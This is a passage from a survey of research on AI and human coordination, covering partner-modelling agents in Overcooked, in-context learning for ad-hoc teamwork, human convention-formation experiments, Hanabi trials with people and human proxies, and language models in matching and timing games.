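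During training, the agent estimates its partner's location using both the partner's true position and the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it. A partner last seen three steps ago must be within three moves of where it was, but after a long absence it could be anywhere. The agent also predicts the partner's next few actions and, separately, its longer-term tendencies. After training, the agent uses only its own observations.

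A narrow view also makes it harder to generate varied training partners, because different strategies can look alike from one cook's position. Yang and colleagues therefore train one network on both cooks' combined views, then train a second to reproduce the first network's summaries from a single cook's view. The second network generates the partners for the ego agent.

With 12 held-out partners, PIP scored 249.0 in an open kitchen, against 165.5 for the best earlier method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 125.8 against 77.3. Its lead was negligible in a kitchen where the cooks must pass items to each other, with a score of 25.4 against 24.0. In a test with 66 people, more of them ranked PIP first than either of two earlier methods.

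In the open kitchen, the improved partner generator alone raised the score from 163.3 to 181.6. Adding the behaviour estimate raised the score to 211.0, adding the location estimate instead raised it to 213.2, and adding both raised it to 249.0. When Yang and colleagues removed the estimates from a trained agent's input, its score dropped most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

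### Adapting in context

Large sequence models suggest a more general approach. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can take a long record of play as input and change its behaviour as the record grows, without changing its weights. If trained on enough examples of adaptation, it might adapt to a new partner in the same way. CooT, or Coordination Transformers (2025), learns from games between agents with complementary behaviour and predicts actions that fit its current partner. The paper reports that CooT did better than earlier methods with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked.

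Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the approach under harder conditions in OvercookedV2 in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents with 80 different teammates and recorded how the agents improved. They then trained two kinds of transformer on these records, which contained about 150 million steps after filtering. Algorithm Distillation learns to continue a record of an agent getting better. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to choose the action an expert would take, after seeing some play with the current teammate. A third method, AMAGO, learned from the same records to maximise reward.

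All the training teammates were products of reinforcement learning, while the test teammates were hand-written programs from four families. The table gives average returns, including those of an agent that acts at random:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

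These averages are a poor measure of adaptation because they depend heavily on how much the teammates can do alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most self-sufficient family earned 35 to 40 points even with the random agent. The transformers scored 0 in those four kitchens when paired with the two least capable families.

In one of the other kitchens, the transformers did much worse than the random agent. With the least capable family, they scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0. OvercookedV2 deducts points for delivering the wrong dish, which may explain the negative scores.

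Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate, which is the stronger evidence against adaptation. Giving the transformers a longer record of play helped only in some settings, and showing them the teammate's actions did not help consistently. Larger models scored slightly higher but still did not improve with experience of a teammate. The change from learned to hand-written teammates does not fully explain the failure, because Jing and colleagues found similar problems with held-out teammates trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest giving sequence models an explicit component for inferring the teammate's policy and rewarding them during training for seeking information about that policy.

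## Conventions that form through repeated interaction

Most methods for inferring a teammate's type assume that the teammate already has a settled way of playing. But two partners who are both still learning can build a convention as they play.

### Matching by chance

Suppose two strangers play the lever game for many rounds with identical, unlabelled levers, and each sees after every round which lever the other pulled. Crawford and Haller (1990) worked out optimal play for repeated games like this in *Learning How to Cooperate*. The players choose at random until they happen to match, and the match serves as a precedent.

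If each round produces a match with probability *p*, the players need an average of 1/*p* rounds to get their first match. With two levers, *p* is ½, so they need two rounds. If they choose afresh from ten levers each round, *p* is 1/10, so they need ten.

With ten levers, players can do better than this by using the fact that a miss sets the two levers they pulled apart from the other eight. If each player then keeps choosing between those two at random, they match half the time, so the expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rounds. With three levers, both can move to the unused one after a miss, so they need at most two rounds and 1.67 on average. This is faster than with two levers, where a miss doesn't set either lever apart.

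Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that players cannot infer from a match whether to repeat it or to switch levers together. Other-play agents had the same difficulty in the two-stage lever game. The best plan is unique with three levers, but not with two, four, or six or more. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need an existing convention, such as "repeat what worked", before they can create a new one.

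They make a similar point about learning by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer had proved that players who learn this way eventually predict each other correctly if their initial beliefs do not rule out what the other player actually does. But a player might be certain that their partner will eventually switch to the left lever for good, and always think the switch is more likely than not to come in the next round. This player keeps pulling left, so if the partner always pulls right, they never match.

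### How descriptions get shorter

People seem to repeat what worked, and the best evidence comes from experiments on language. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on opposite sides of a screen and gave each the same 12 abstract figures, made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other to match it. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

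One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures.

Descriptions also got shorter within a round, as fewer figures remained to choose from. They shortened by 4.6 words with each position filled in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth. By then the pairs had names for the figures and no longer depended much on elimination.

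Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two partners create these names together. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more or suggests something else. The share of placements that needed only a description and an acceptance rose from 18 per cent in the first round to 84 per cent in the sixth.

### From one partner to a community

A name like "the ice skater" may mean nothing to someone who missed the earlier rounds. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again. Yet communities develop words that strangers understand. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain both facts with one model.

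In their model, a speaker chooses a description *u* for an object *o* by weighing how well it informs the listener against how long it is:

U(u; o) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u)

L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks the right object, c(u) is the penalty for using the description, and *w* sets how much that penalty matters. The logarithm makes it much worse to mislead a listener than to leave them guessing.

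Suppose there are two objects and two words, and the speaker thinks each word has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the intended object to this listener. A single word misleads the listener 45 per cent of the time. Using both words misleads the listener only when both are misunderstood, about 20 per cent of the time. In about half of cases the two words conflict, and the listener has to guess. The longer description is therefore worth the extra effort at first. After it has worked a few times, the speaker becomes confident that either word is enough and drops one.

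To explain what happens with a new partner, the model has two levels. Let φₖ be the meanings that partner *k* uses, Θ the pattern of meanings across the community, and Dₖ what the speaker has observed of partner *k*. The speaker updates beliefs about both levels at once:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ)

One partner's habits could be personal quirks, so they change the speaker's beliefs about Θ only a little. If several partners use the same name for something, the speaker comes to expect it from strangers too.

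Hawkins and colleagues compared this with two simpler models. A speaker who keeps separate beliefs about every partner starts from scratch with each new one, so the community never agrees on anything. A speaker who treats all partners as the same person doesn't return to long descriptions with a stranger, but keeps using names the stranger may not share. In simulations of the second model, agreement between current partners dropped from 99 to 85 per cent when speakers changed partners.

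They then tested the models on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person described and identified four tangram figures over 16 trials with one partner, then did the same with each of the other two group members. An avatar showed when the partner had changed. Descriptions got shorter over the trials with each partner and longer again after each change. But people's first descriptions to each new partner also got shorter as they moved through the group, and members who were not currently playing together increasingly used the same words. Only the two-level model predicted all three changes in length.

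An earlier study by Fay and colleagues found a similar gradual carry-over in communities of eight people who communicated through drawings, but it included only four groups. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that pairs who developed conventions for one set of tangrams also carried them over to figures they had not practised with.

### Agreement without a leader

The people in these groups knew when they had a new partner. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, asked whether a population could agree if its members knew much less. They placed 24 people at a time in an online network. In each round, two neighbours saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if not. The face stayed the same throughout. Players didn't know how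 large the group was and had no incentive to agree with anyone except their current partner.

The outcome depended on who met whom. When players had only four neighbours, arranged in a ring, some groups reached a 50 per cent success rate as early as round 4. Progress then slowed, and after 25 rounds success was still below 75 per cent. Clusters of neighbours had settled on different names, and the most popular name was used by a third of the population on average. Groups in which each player had four randomly chosen neighbours did no better.

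When any two players could be paired, they matched less often at first because they seldom met the same person twice. But local habits had no time to form, and the whole population settled on one name between rounds 20 and 22. The same thing happened in groups of 48. Early success with a few regular partners can therefore hinder a wider convention, much as training with one fixed partner does in self-play.

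### Overturning a convention

Once everyone in a group uses the same name for something, nobody gains by changing alone. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to change an established name. They recruited 194 people for ten groups of 20 to 30 and let each group settle on a name for a face. They then introduced confederates who pushed a different name.

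In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population, the old convention survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the population switched. In one matched pair of groups, the new name took over only in the group with one more confederate.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which players choose whichever name would have matched most often in the encounters they remember. Suppose a player remembers 12 encounters, roughly the length that best fitted the data, and a quarter of the population uses the new name. The chance that the player met the new name in more than half of those encounters is about 1.4 per cent. If 15 per cent of the population uses it, the chance is about 0.07 per cent. Each player who switches makes others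 more likely to switch, and the confederates never abandon the new name. When players remember fewer encounters, the new name is more likely to make up a majority of them by chance, so a smaller minority is enough to change the convention.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure depends on the setting. Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and people may also be attached to an old convention for reasons other than money. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) uses a more general model to argue that much smaller minorities may be enough to change a convention. Researchers have since run similar experiments on populations of language models.

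### Separating the task from the partner

An agent that has to learn conventions with one person after another should not have to relearn the task each time. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divided an agent's policy into two parts to avoid this:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z)

The agent uses the same task module *g* with every partner and learns a separate partner module *hᵢ* for each partner *i*. In state *s*, *g* gives a probability for each action and passes a summary *z* of the state to *hᵢ*. Training also pushes *g* towards the average of the agent's policies with all its partners.

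Suppose only one lever gives a reward. The agent pulls it with every partner, so the task module learns to choose it, and that choice also works with a new partner. If two levers give equal rewards and partners are split between them, the task module gives each a probability of ½. For a partner who prefers the left lever, the partner module might give left 0.9 and right 0.1, so the combined policy pulls left 90 per cent of the time. With a new partner, the agent starts with a fresh partner module and explores only the two good levers.

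This design assumes that partners keep their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people who played lever games over the internet and could communicate only through their choices. Each pair had five tries at three games, then moved on to three new ones. On their first try at a new game with two equally good levers, pairs did much better if those were the same two levers as in an earlier game than if they were a different combination.

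The agents played only with simulated partners. Some were trained by self-play, some were written by hand, and one test used policies built from the recorded choices of the human pairs. The tasks were lever games, a block-placing game in which only one player sees the target pattern, and a version of Hanabi with a single colour. The two-part policy generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives when training pushed *g* towards the average. It also did better on changed tasks with familiar partners, but Shih and colleagues had designed those partners to keep their conventions and did not run this test in Hanabi. The agent always knew which partner it was playing with.

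### People and language models over many rounds

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tangram experiment in October 2025 with OpenAI's language model GPT-5. Partners took turns describing and identifying ten figures for 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. Participants did not know in advance whether their partner was a person.

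| Pair | Accuracy, first block of ten | Accuracy, fifth block | Words per description, fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so they had no ready-made code. They built one quickly, reaching 86 per cent by the second block, but did not keep it short. Mixed pairs improved much more slowly. As in cross-play, both kinds of player did well with their own kind but badly with the other.

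When people were paired with GPT-5, neither side adapted enough. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not take up, and they wrote longer messages to it than to other people. A description that had worked the last time was more likely to be reused in similar words in every combination except when GPT-5 described figures to a person, where success made no detectable difference. People mostly described the figures with comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied on the shapes and their positions.

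Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as brief as people's, and it now reused successful ones more often. Mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate, but still fell well short of human pairs and shared fewer words from one block to the next. Jones and colleagues suspect the gap remains because people and GPT-5 interpret the figures too differently to build on each other's descriptions.

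Results from other studies depend on whether the person or the model does the describing. According to Jones and colleagues, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) trained models to communicate successfully in few words, and these models formed conventions with human listeners. However, the model always spoke, so it never had to learn a name that a person had invented. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reversed the roles in 200 games, with people describing things to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without knowing it was a model. Many participants thought they had to change their wording every time. After the researchers removed the least consistent 35.5 per cent, the rest showed clear signs of forming conventions. People can evidently settle into short names with a model that only has to listen, but excluding the least consistent speakers makes this look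 more common than it was.

People may also develop different habits with an AI partner than with a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Players could chat before every round. With a human partner, the most common strategy, used by 40 per cent of people, was to copy the partner's last move. Nobody used this strategy with the AI. Forty per cent cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner.

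People had only one partner in both Jones and colleagues' study and the GPT-4o study, so it is unknown whether a convention built with one AI agent would survive a switch to another. If people treat a new agent as they treat a new person, they would return to longer descriptions at first and carry over names only after several agents had understood them. They might carry names over sooner if they knew the new agent was a copy of the old one, but a copy with no record of the earlier games would not know those names.

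## Trials with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

The people who named tangram figures with GPT-5 had 50 rounds to build up shared names. Trials of game-playing agents usually give people only a few short games with each agent, so the agent has to fit the habits people already have. Researchers disagree about whether agents should learn those habits from records of human play.

### Cloning people in Overcooked

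Carroll and colleagues used such records in their 2019 Overcooked study. They trained a network to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning, and had it play by taking the actions it predicted. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this clone as its fixed partner. When paired with real people, this agent did better than self-play agents, which had trained only with partners that played as they did.

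Clones learn only from situations in the records, so one odd move can lead to a situation where they have no example to copy. An agent trained with a clone may then adapt to mistakes that no person would make.

Strouse and colleagues trained their fictitious co-play agent without human data, pairing it with self-play agents saved at different stages of learning. It scored higher with people than both self-play agents and agents trained with a human clone did, and people preferred it as a partner. A varied set of artificial partners can therefore be more useful for training than an imitation of people, at least when the imitation is as limited as a clone.

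### Overcooked trials in 2026

Many later methods also train without human data. Kang and colleagues tested their state-blocking agents against six other methods with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each of the five standard kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, both with people and with an agent trained to imitate people. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for teamwork. Scores were generally lower with people than with other agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in people's experience of the game.

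Yang and colleagues ran their trial in a similar game about making burritos, in which both cooks see only the area around them. After a tutorial, 66 people played one two-minute game with each of three agents in random order. One was PIP, the researchers' own method. The other two were GAMMA, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, and GOAT, from *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. People rated the agents from 1 to 7:

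| Agent | Average score | People who ranked it first | Predictability | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 | 3.11 | 3.18 |
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 | 4.83 | 5.27 |

In both trials, people liked the highest-scoring agent best, but agents with higher scores do not always get higher ratings. In Jha and colleagues' trial, people rated CEC above E3T, which scored higher. Even in the burrito trial, GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA, though within the margin of error, and received lower ratings in all six categories.

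These trials provide little evidence about longer partnerships. Kang and colleagues' participants had one minute with each method in each kitchen, hardly enough to learn a partner's habits. Developers also usually run the trials of their own new methods and train the competing agents.

### Two trials in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Since some decks are much harder than others, the researchers gave each deck to two people, one playing with each agent.

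| Agent | Average score with people | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |

The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few players. But the averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives. If those games had counted as 0, as they do under the published rules, the averages would have been at most 13.75 and 3.75.

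The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, but it scored less than half that with people. Agents that differ only in seed can evidently share habits that people do not have.

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live and 15 for people paired with the best rule-based agent. The other-play agent was therefore about as good a partner as the best rule-based agent, although the scores come from different groups of players.

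*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of agent. Twenty-nine people each played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. The partner changed after three games, but the players did not know which agent was which. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular.

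Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Only the ratings of mental effort did not clearly favor either agent. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

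Even people who did well with the other-play agent disliked it. Three of them reached 24 points in a game with it, and their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. Human players also often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards, whereas other-play prepares an agent for partners designed to play without prior agreement.

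The trial shows that people can have very different experiences with two agents that score similarly. It does not prove that the agents were equally good. Siu and colleagues did not give both agents the same decks, so luck could have hidden a moderate difference.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) supports this with a larger trial, in which 241 people played Hanabi with agents that included SmartBot and three levels of off-belief learning. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than some measures from games between AI agents, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents.

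Ratings are hard to compare across trials because researchers ask different questions. Kang and colleagues had participants rate a single statement about teamwork, while Siu and colleagues had them rate 12 statements after each game and eight more at the end. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires, partly from a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents.

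### Human proxies and a shared benchmark

Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Siu and colleagues needed up to two and a half hours for each participant to play six games and a practice round. Many researchers therefore test their agents with human proxies, which are models trained on records of human play.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies that everyone could use as test partners in Hanabi. They first trained clones on 147,621 games from hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players and the rest three. The clones played badly, losing all three lives in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games when they played with copies of themselves.

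To make the clones sturdier without losing their human style, Dizdarević and colleagues trained them further by self-play. Training minimised

(1 − λ) L_RL + λ D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_RL is the standard reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the agent scores more points. D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities differ from the original clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on D. The proxy would remain a clone at λ = 1 and could drift into private conventions at λ = 0. The researchers found that training with λ = 0 produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

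The finished two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, and almost never lost all their lives. They gave hints about as often as people do and had about as much information about the cards they played. Their most likely action matched the person's in 63 per cent of the two-player situations held back for testing, slightly less often than the original clones. We shouldn't expect a perfect match, since there is often more than one sensible move.

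Entrants to the challenge may train on only 3,079 of the games, about 2 per cent of the total. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train with them. Each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games. The table gives average scores from the first leaderboard, published in June 2025, with lost games counted as 0.

| Method | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
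|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | open games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | open games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | open games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | all games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
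| The proxies themselves | all games | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning led the two-player game without using any human data. In the three-player game, the language model DeepSeek-R1 was given a description of the site's conventions and scored 14.62 points, coming first among the entries limited to the open games. However, it played only 100 games, and its lead over the improved clone was small.

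Average scores don't distinguish methods that usually play moderately well from those that alternate between good games and very bad ones. In two-player Hanabi, other-play had a higher median than fictitious co-play (19 versus 16) but a slightly lower average, so it must have done well in many games and lost all three lives in many others.

### What a proxy can miss

Scores also depend on the human proxy. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with the proxy in the original off-belief study and 21.04 with the proxies in the challenge. Both kinds of proxy learned from large records of online games, but only the challenge's proxies had the extra training. Either kind might play more like a real person. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their proxies with people, a step they describe as the ultimate validation.

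To find out which human conventions cloning preserves, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's open games. They measured its convention gap, which is how much less often its plays failed than the literal content of the hints predicted. When the clone played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about it, the gap was 59.9 percentage points, about the same as for level-5 off-belief agents. When it played its newest card after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone had learned that people sometimes play a card nobody has hinted at, but not how to tell when this is safe. When it played its newest card without a hint, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time.

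Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to how rarely these plays occur in the records. A clone of level-5 agents, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of its source's conventions, and clones trained on more data kept more. The human clone's partner may also have contributed to its failures. The clone was too weak to play with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with a level-5 agent, which seldom uses indirect hints the way people do. A real person might have misread some of those hints too. The challenge's proxies learned from far more games and had further training, so they may have kept the rare conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

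The records are a selective sample of human play. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. The two-player games open to entrants average 23.37 points and none scored below 13, so they contain few examples of people recovering from a bad start. Members of a board game club may never have seen the conventions that players on hanab.live learn.

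Proxies also adapt less than people do. The proxies in the challenge take the current game's history into account, so a partner's unexpected hint can change how they play for the rest of that game, but they do not learn from one game to the next. Siu and colleagues' participants scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first, probably because they were still learning. Tests with proxies would not measure an agent's ability to benefit from such learning, or capture the frustration that makes a person stop trying.

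### Do agents need human data?

In Overcooked, fictitious co-play did better with people than agents trained with a human clone did. The order was reversed in two-player Hanabi, where the clone's best response scored 19.41 with the proxies and fictitious co-play scored 14.01. The Hanabi comparison used proxies instead of people and only one fictitious co-play agent, but differences between the games could plausibly explain the reversal. Two cooks can see each other and have few sensible routes, so a varied population may cover most of what people do. A population of Hanabi agents is much less likely to include the conventions that a particular group of people uses.

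Off-belief learning complicates this explanation because it used no human data and still beat both methods. People also use its main convention, playing a card after a colour hint. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of small human datasets.

Larger datasets seem to help more. A best response to a clone trained on all the two-player games averaged 22.59, almost as high as the proxies' own score. This figure probably overstates the benefit with real people, because the proxies began as clones of the same games. Still, some of what people on hanab.live know would be very hard to work out from the rules. No level of off-belief learning came close to their use of indirect hints, but an agent could learn these from game records or the published conventions. SmartBot's popularity also suggests that knowledge of human conventions is valuable even when it comes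 from a programmer instead of a dataset.

Knowing a group's conventions helps only with partners who share them. An agent that has learned hanab.live's conventions might mistake a casual player's literal hint for a coded instruction and play the wrong card, losing the team a life.

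## Language models as partners

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with far more information than an agent that learns the lever game from scratch. If the levers had names, it could predict which one a stranger would pick, and its training text may have included the published Hanabi conventions. Different developers also train their models on much the same text, so their models may pick the same options. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed to agree on a signalling convention.

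The simplest way to use a language model is to have it play the game itself. A program describes the situation and the possible moves in words, the model chooses a move, and the program carries it out and describes the result. Designers can also use a language model to guide a separate reinforcement learner, or to interpret a teammate's behaviour for an agent that can already play.

### Matching games between models

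Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. In the first condition, any valid answer would do. In the second, players earned a reward only if they
matched a partner's answer, and in the third, only if they gave a different one. People had human partners and models had model partners. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

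| Pair | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Pairs of different models matched more often than people did, although some of these pairs came from the same developer. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each other 85 per cent of the time and copies of GPT-4o 74 per cent, but copies of a small DeepSeek model matched only 39 per cent of the time. The tests date from November 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those tested.

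The models matched partly because they tended to give the same answers anyway, but they also changed their answers to suit the task. They chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79 per cent of the time when they had to match. Mehta and colleagues had seen the same shift towards 1 in people.

This similarity is a handicap when players need to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 per cent of the time even when they were supposed to give different answers.

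The models could give other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12 per cent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy or a person made little difference on average.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in games with payoff tables and told each model that its partner was a copy of itself. In one game, two players earn 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each player randomises so that the other cannot gain by changing, both earn 1.2 on average. The researchers scored this result as 0, the best joint payoff as 1 and the worst as −1.

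Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other 11 were smaller open-weight models, and their results varied much more. Several scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently.

Playing in teams of two or three was harder still. Most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark when two teams had to match each other's mix of choices. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that beliefs about teammates are harder to form because a team can divide its choices in many ways. Because of the cost, they did not test the two stronger models in teams.

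### Models and people find different things salient

Models that often match each other may not match people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on the questions that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its score is the chance of a match multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

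People trying to match each other's answers scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the score fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Only about half the pairs in such a mixture include both a person and a model, so the drop for those pairs was probably larger. The researchers compared recorded answers, and nobody played with a model live.

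People and models diverged on some questions. Given a choice of five prizes, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly chose "win money", while models trying to match most often chose "win chocolate". Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

Improving coordination between models can even move their choices away from people's. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, and models tended to choose whichever option came first. Aharon and colleagues then told the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models almost always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States, and scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a model that chooses Ontario still fails to coordinate with a person who chooses Florida.

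Telling GPT-oss-120B which city it and its partner came from worked better, reducing the loss from mixing its answers with people's to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. More reasoning did not reliably help, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to local significance. With the Nottingham instruction and a high reasoning setting, it often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

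People and GPT-5 also did poorly together in live games with tangram figures, and people may not notice such a mismatch. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to describe figures in a more human style, 59 per cent of its partners thought it was a person.

### Reading a partner's timing

The players in these matching games had to agree on an answer without seeing anything their partner did. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) tested whether players can learn from a partner's behaviour. It used a simplified version of The Mind, a card game in which two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order. There are no turns and the players cannot communicate, so the main clue to a partner's cards is how long that partner waits.

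The researchers programmed five partners. One waits half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card, so if the last card was 20 and it holds a 40, it waits ten seconds. Another assumes that the longer the other player waits, the less likely they are to hold a low card, and it plays once it is 85 per cent sure that its own card is lower. Two others follow the same rules but also adjust to the other player's tempo, and the fifth plays at random.

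The players were 150 people and ten language models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When a program told them how much time had passed, the best models played cards in the right order at least as often as people did. Versions that operated the game through its ordinary screen could match people's success rate but took much longer.

People improved more with experience than GPT-6 Astra did. With the partner that waits in proportion to the gap and adjusts its tempo, people's error rate fell from 18.8 per cent in the first third of their cards to 12.6 per cent in the last third, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 9.5 to 9.4 per cent. With the tempo-adjusting partner that treats silence as evidence, people's error rate fell from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent. The model made fewer mistakes from the start, so it had less room to improve.

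The models' timing was also fragile. Asking for a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second changed how long they waited, apparently because they responded partly to the number of requests.

### Steering a reinforcement learner with language

A language model can influence an agent's conventions without playing the game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) summarises one method, which Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh proposed in 2023. A person first describes the strategy they expect the agent to follow. A language model turns this description into a prior policy, which gives a probability for each action. The agent then learns by reinforcement, but training favours strategies that agree with the prior.

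One way to combine the two is to have the agent choose the action with the highest value of

Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ, instruction)

Here Q is the reward the agent expects from action *a* after history τ, *p* is the language model's probability for that action, and λ sets the prior's weight.

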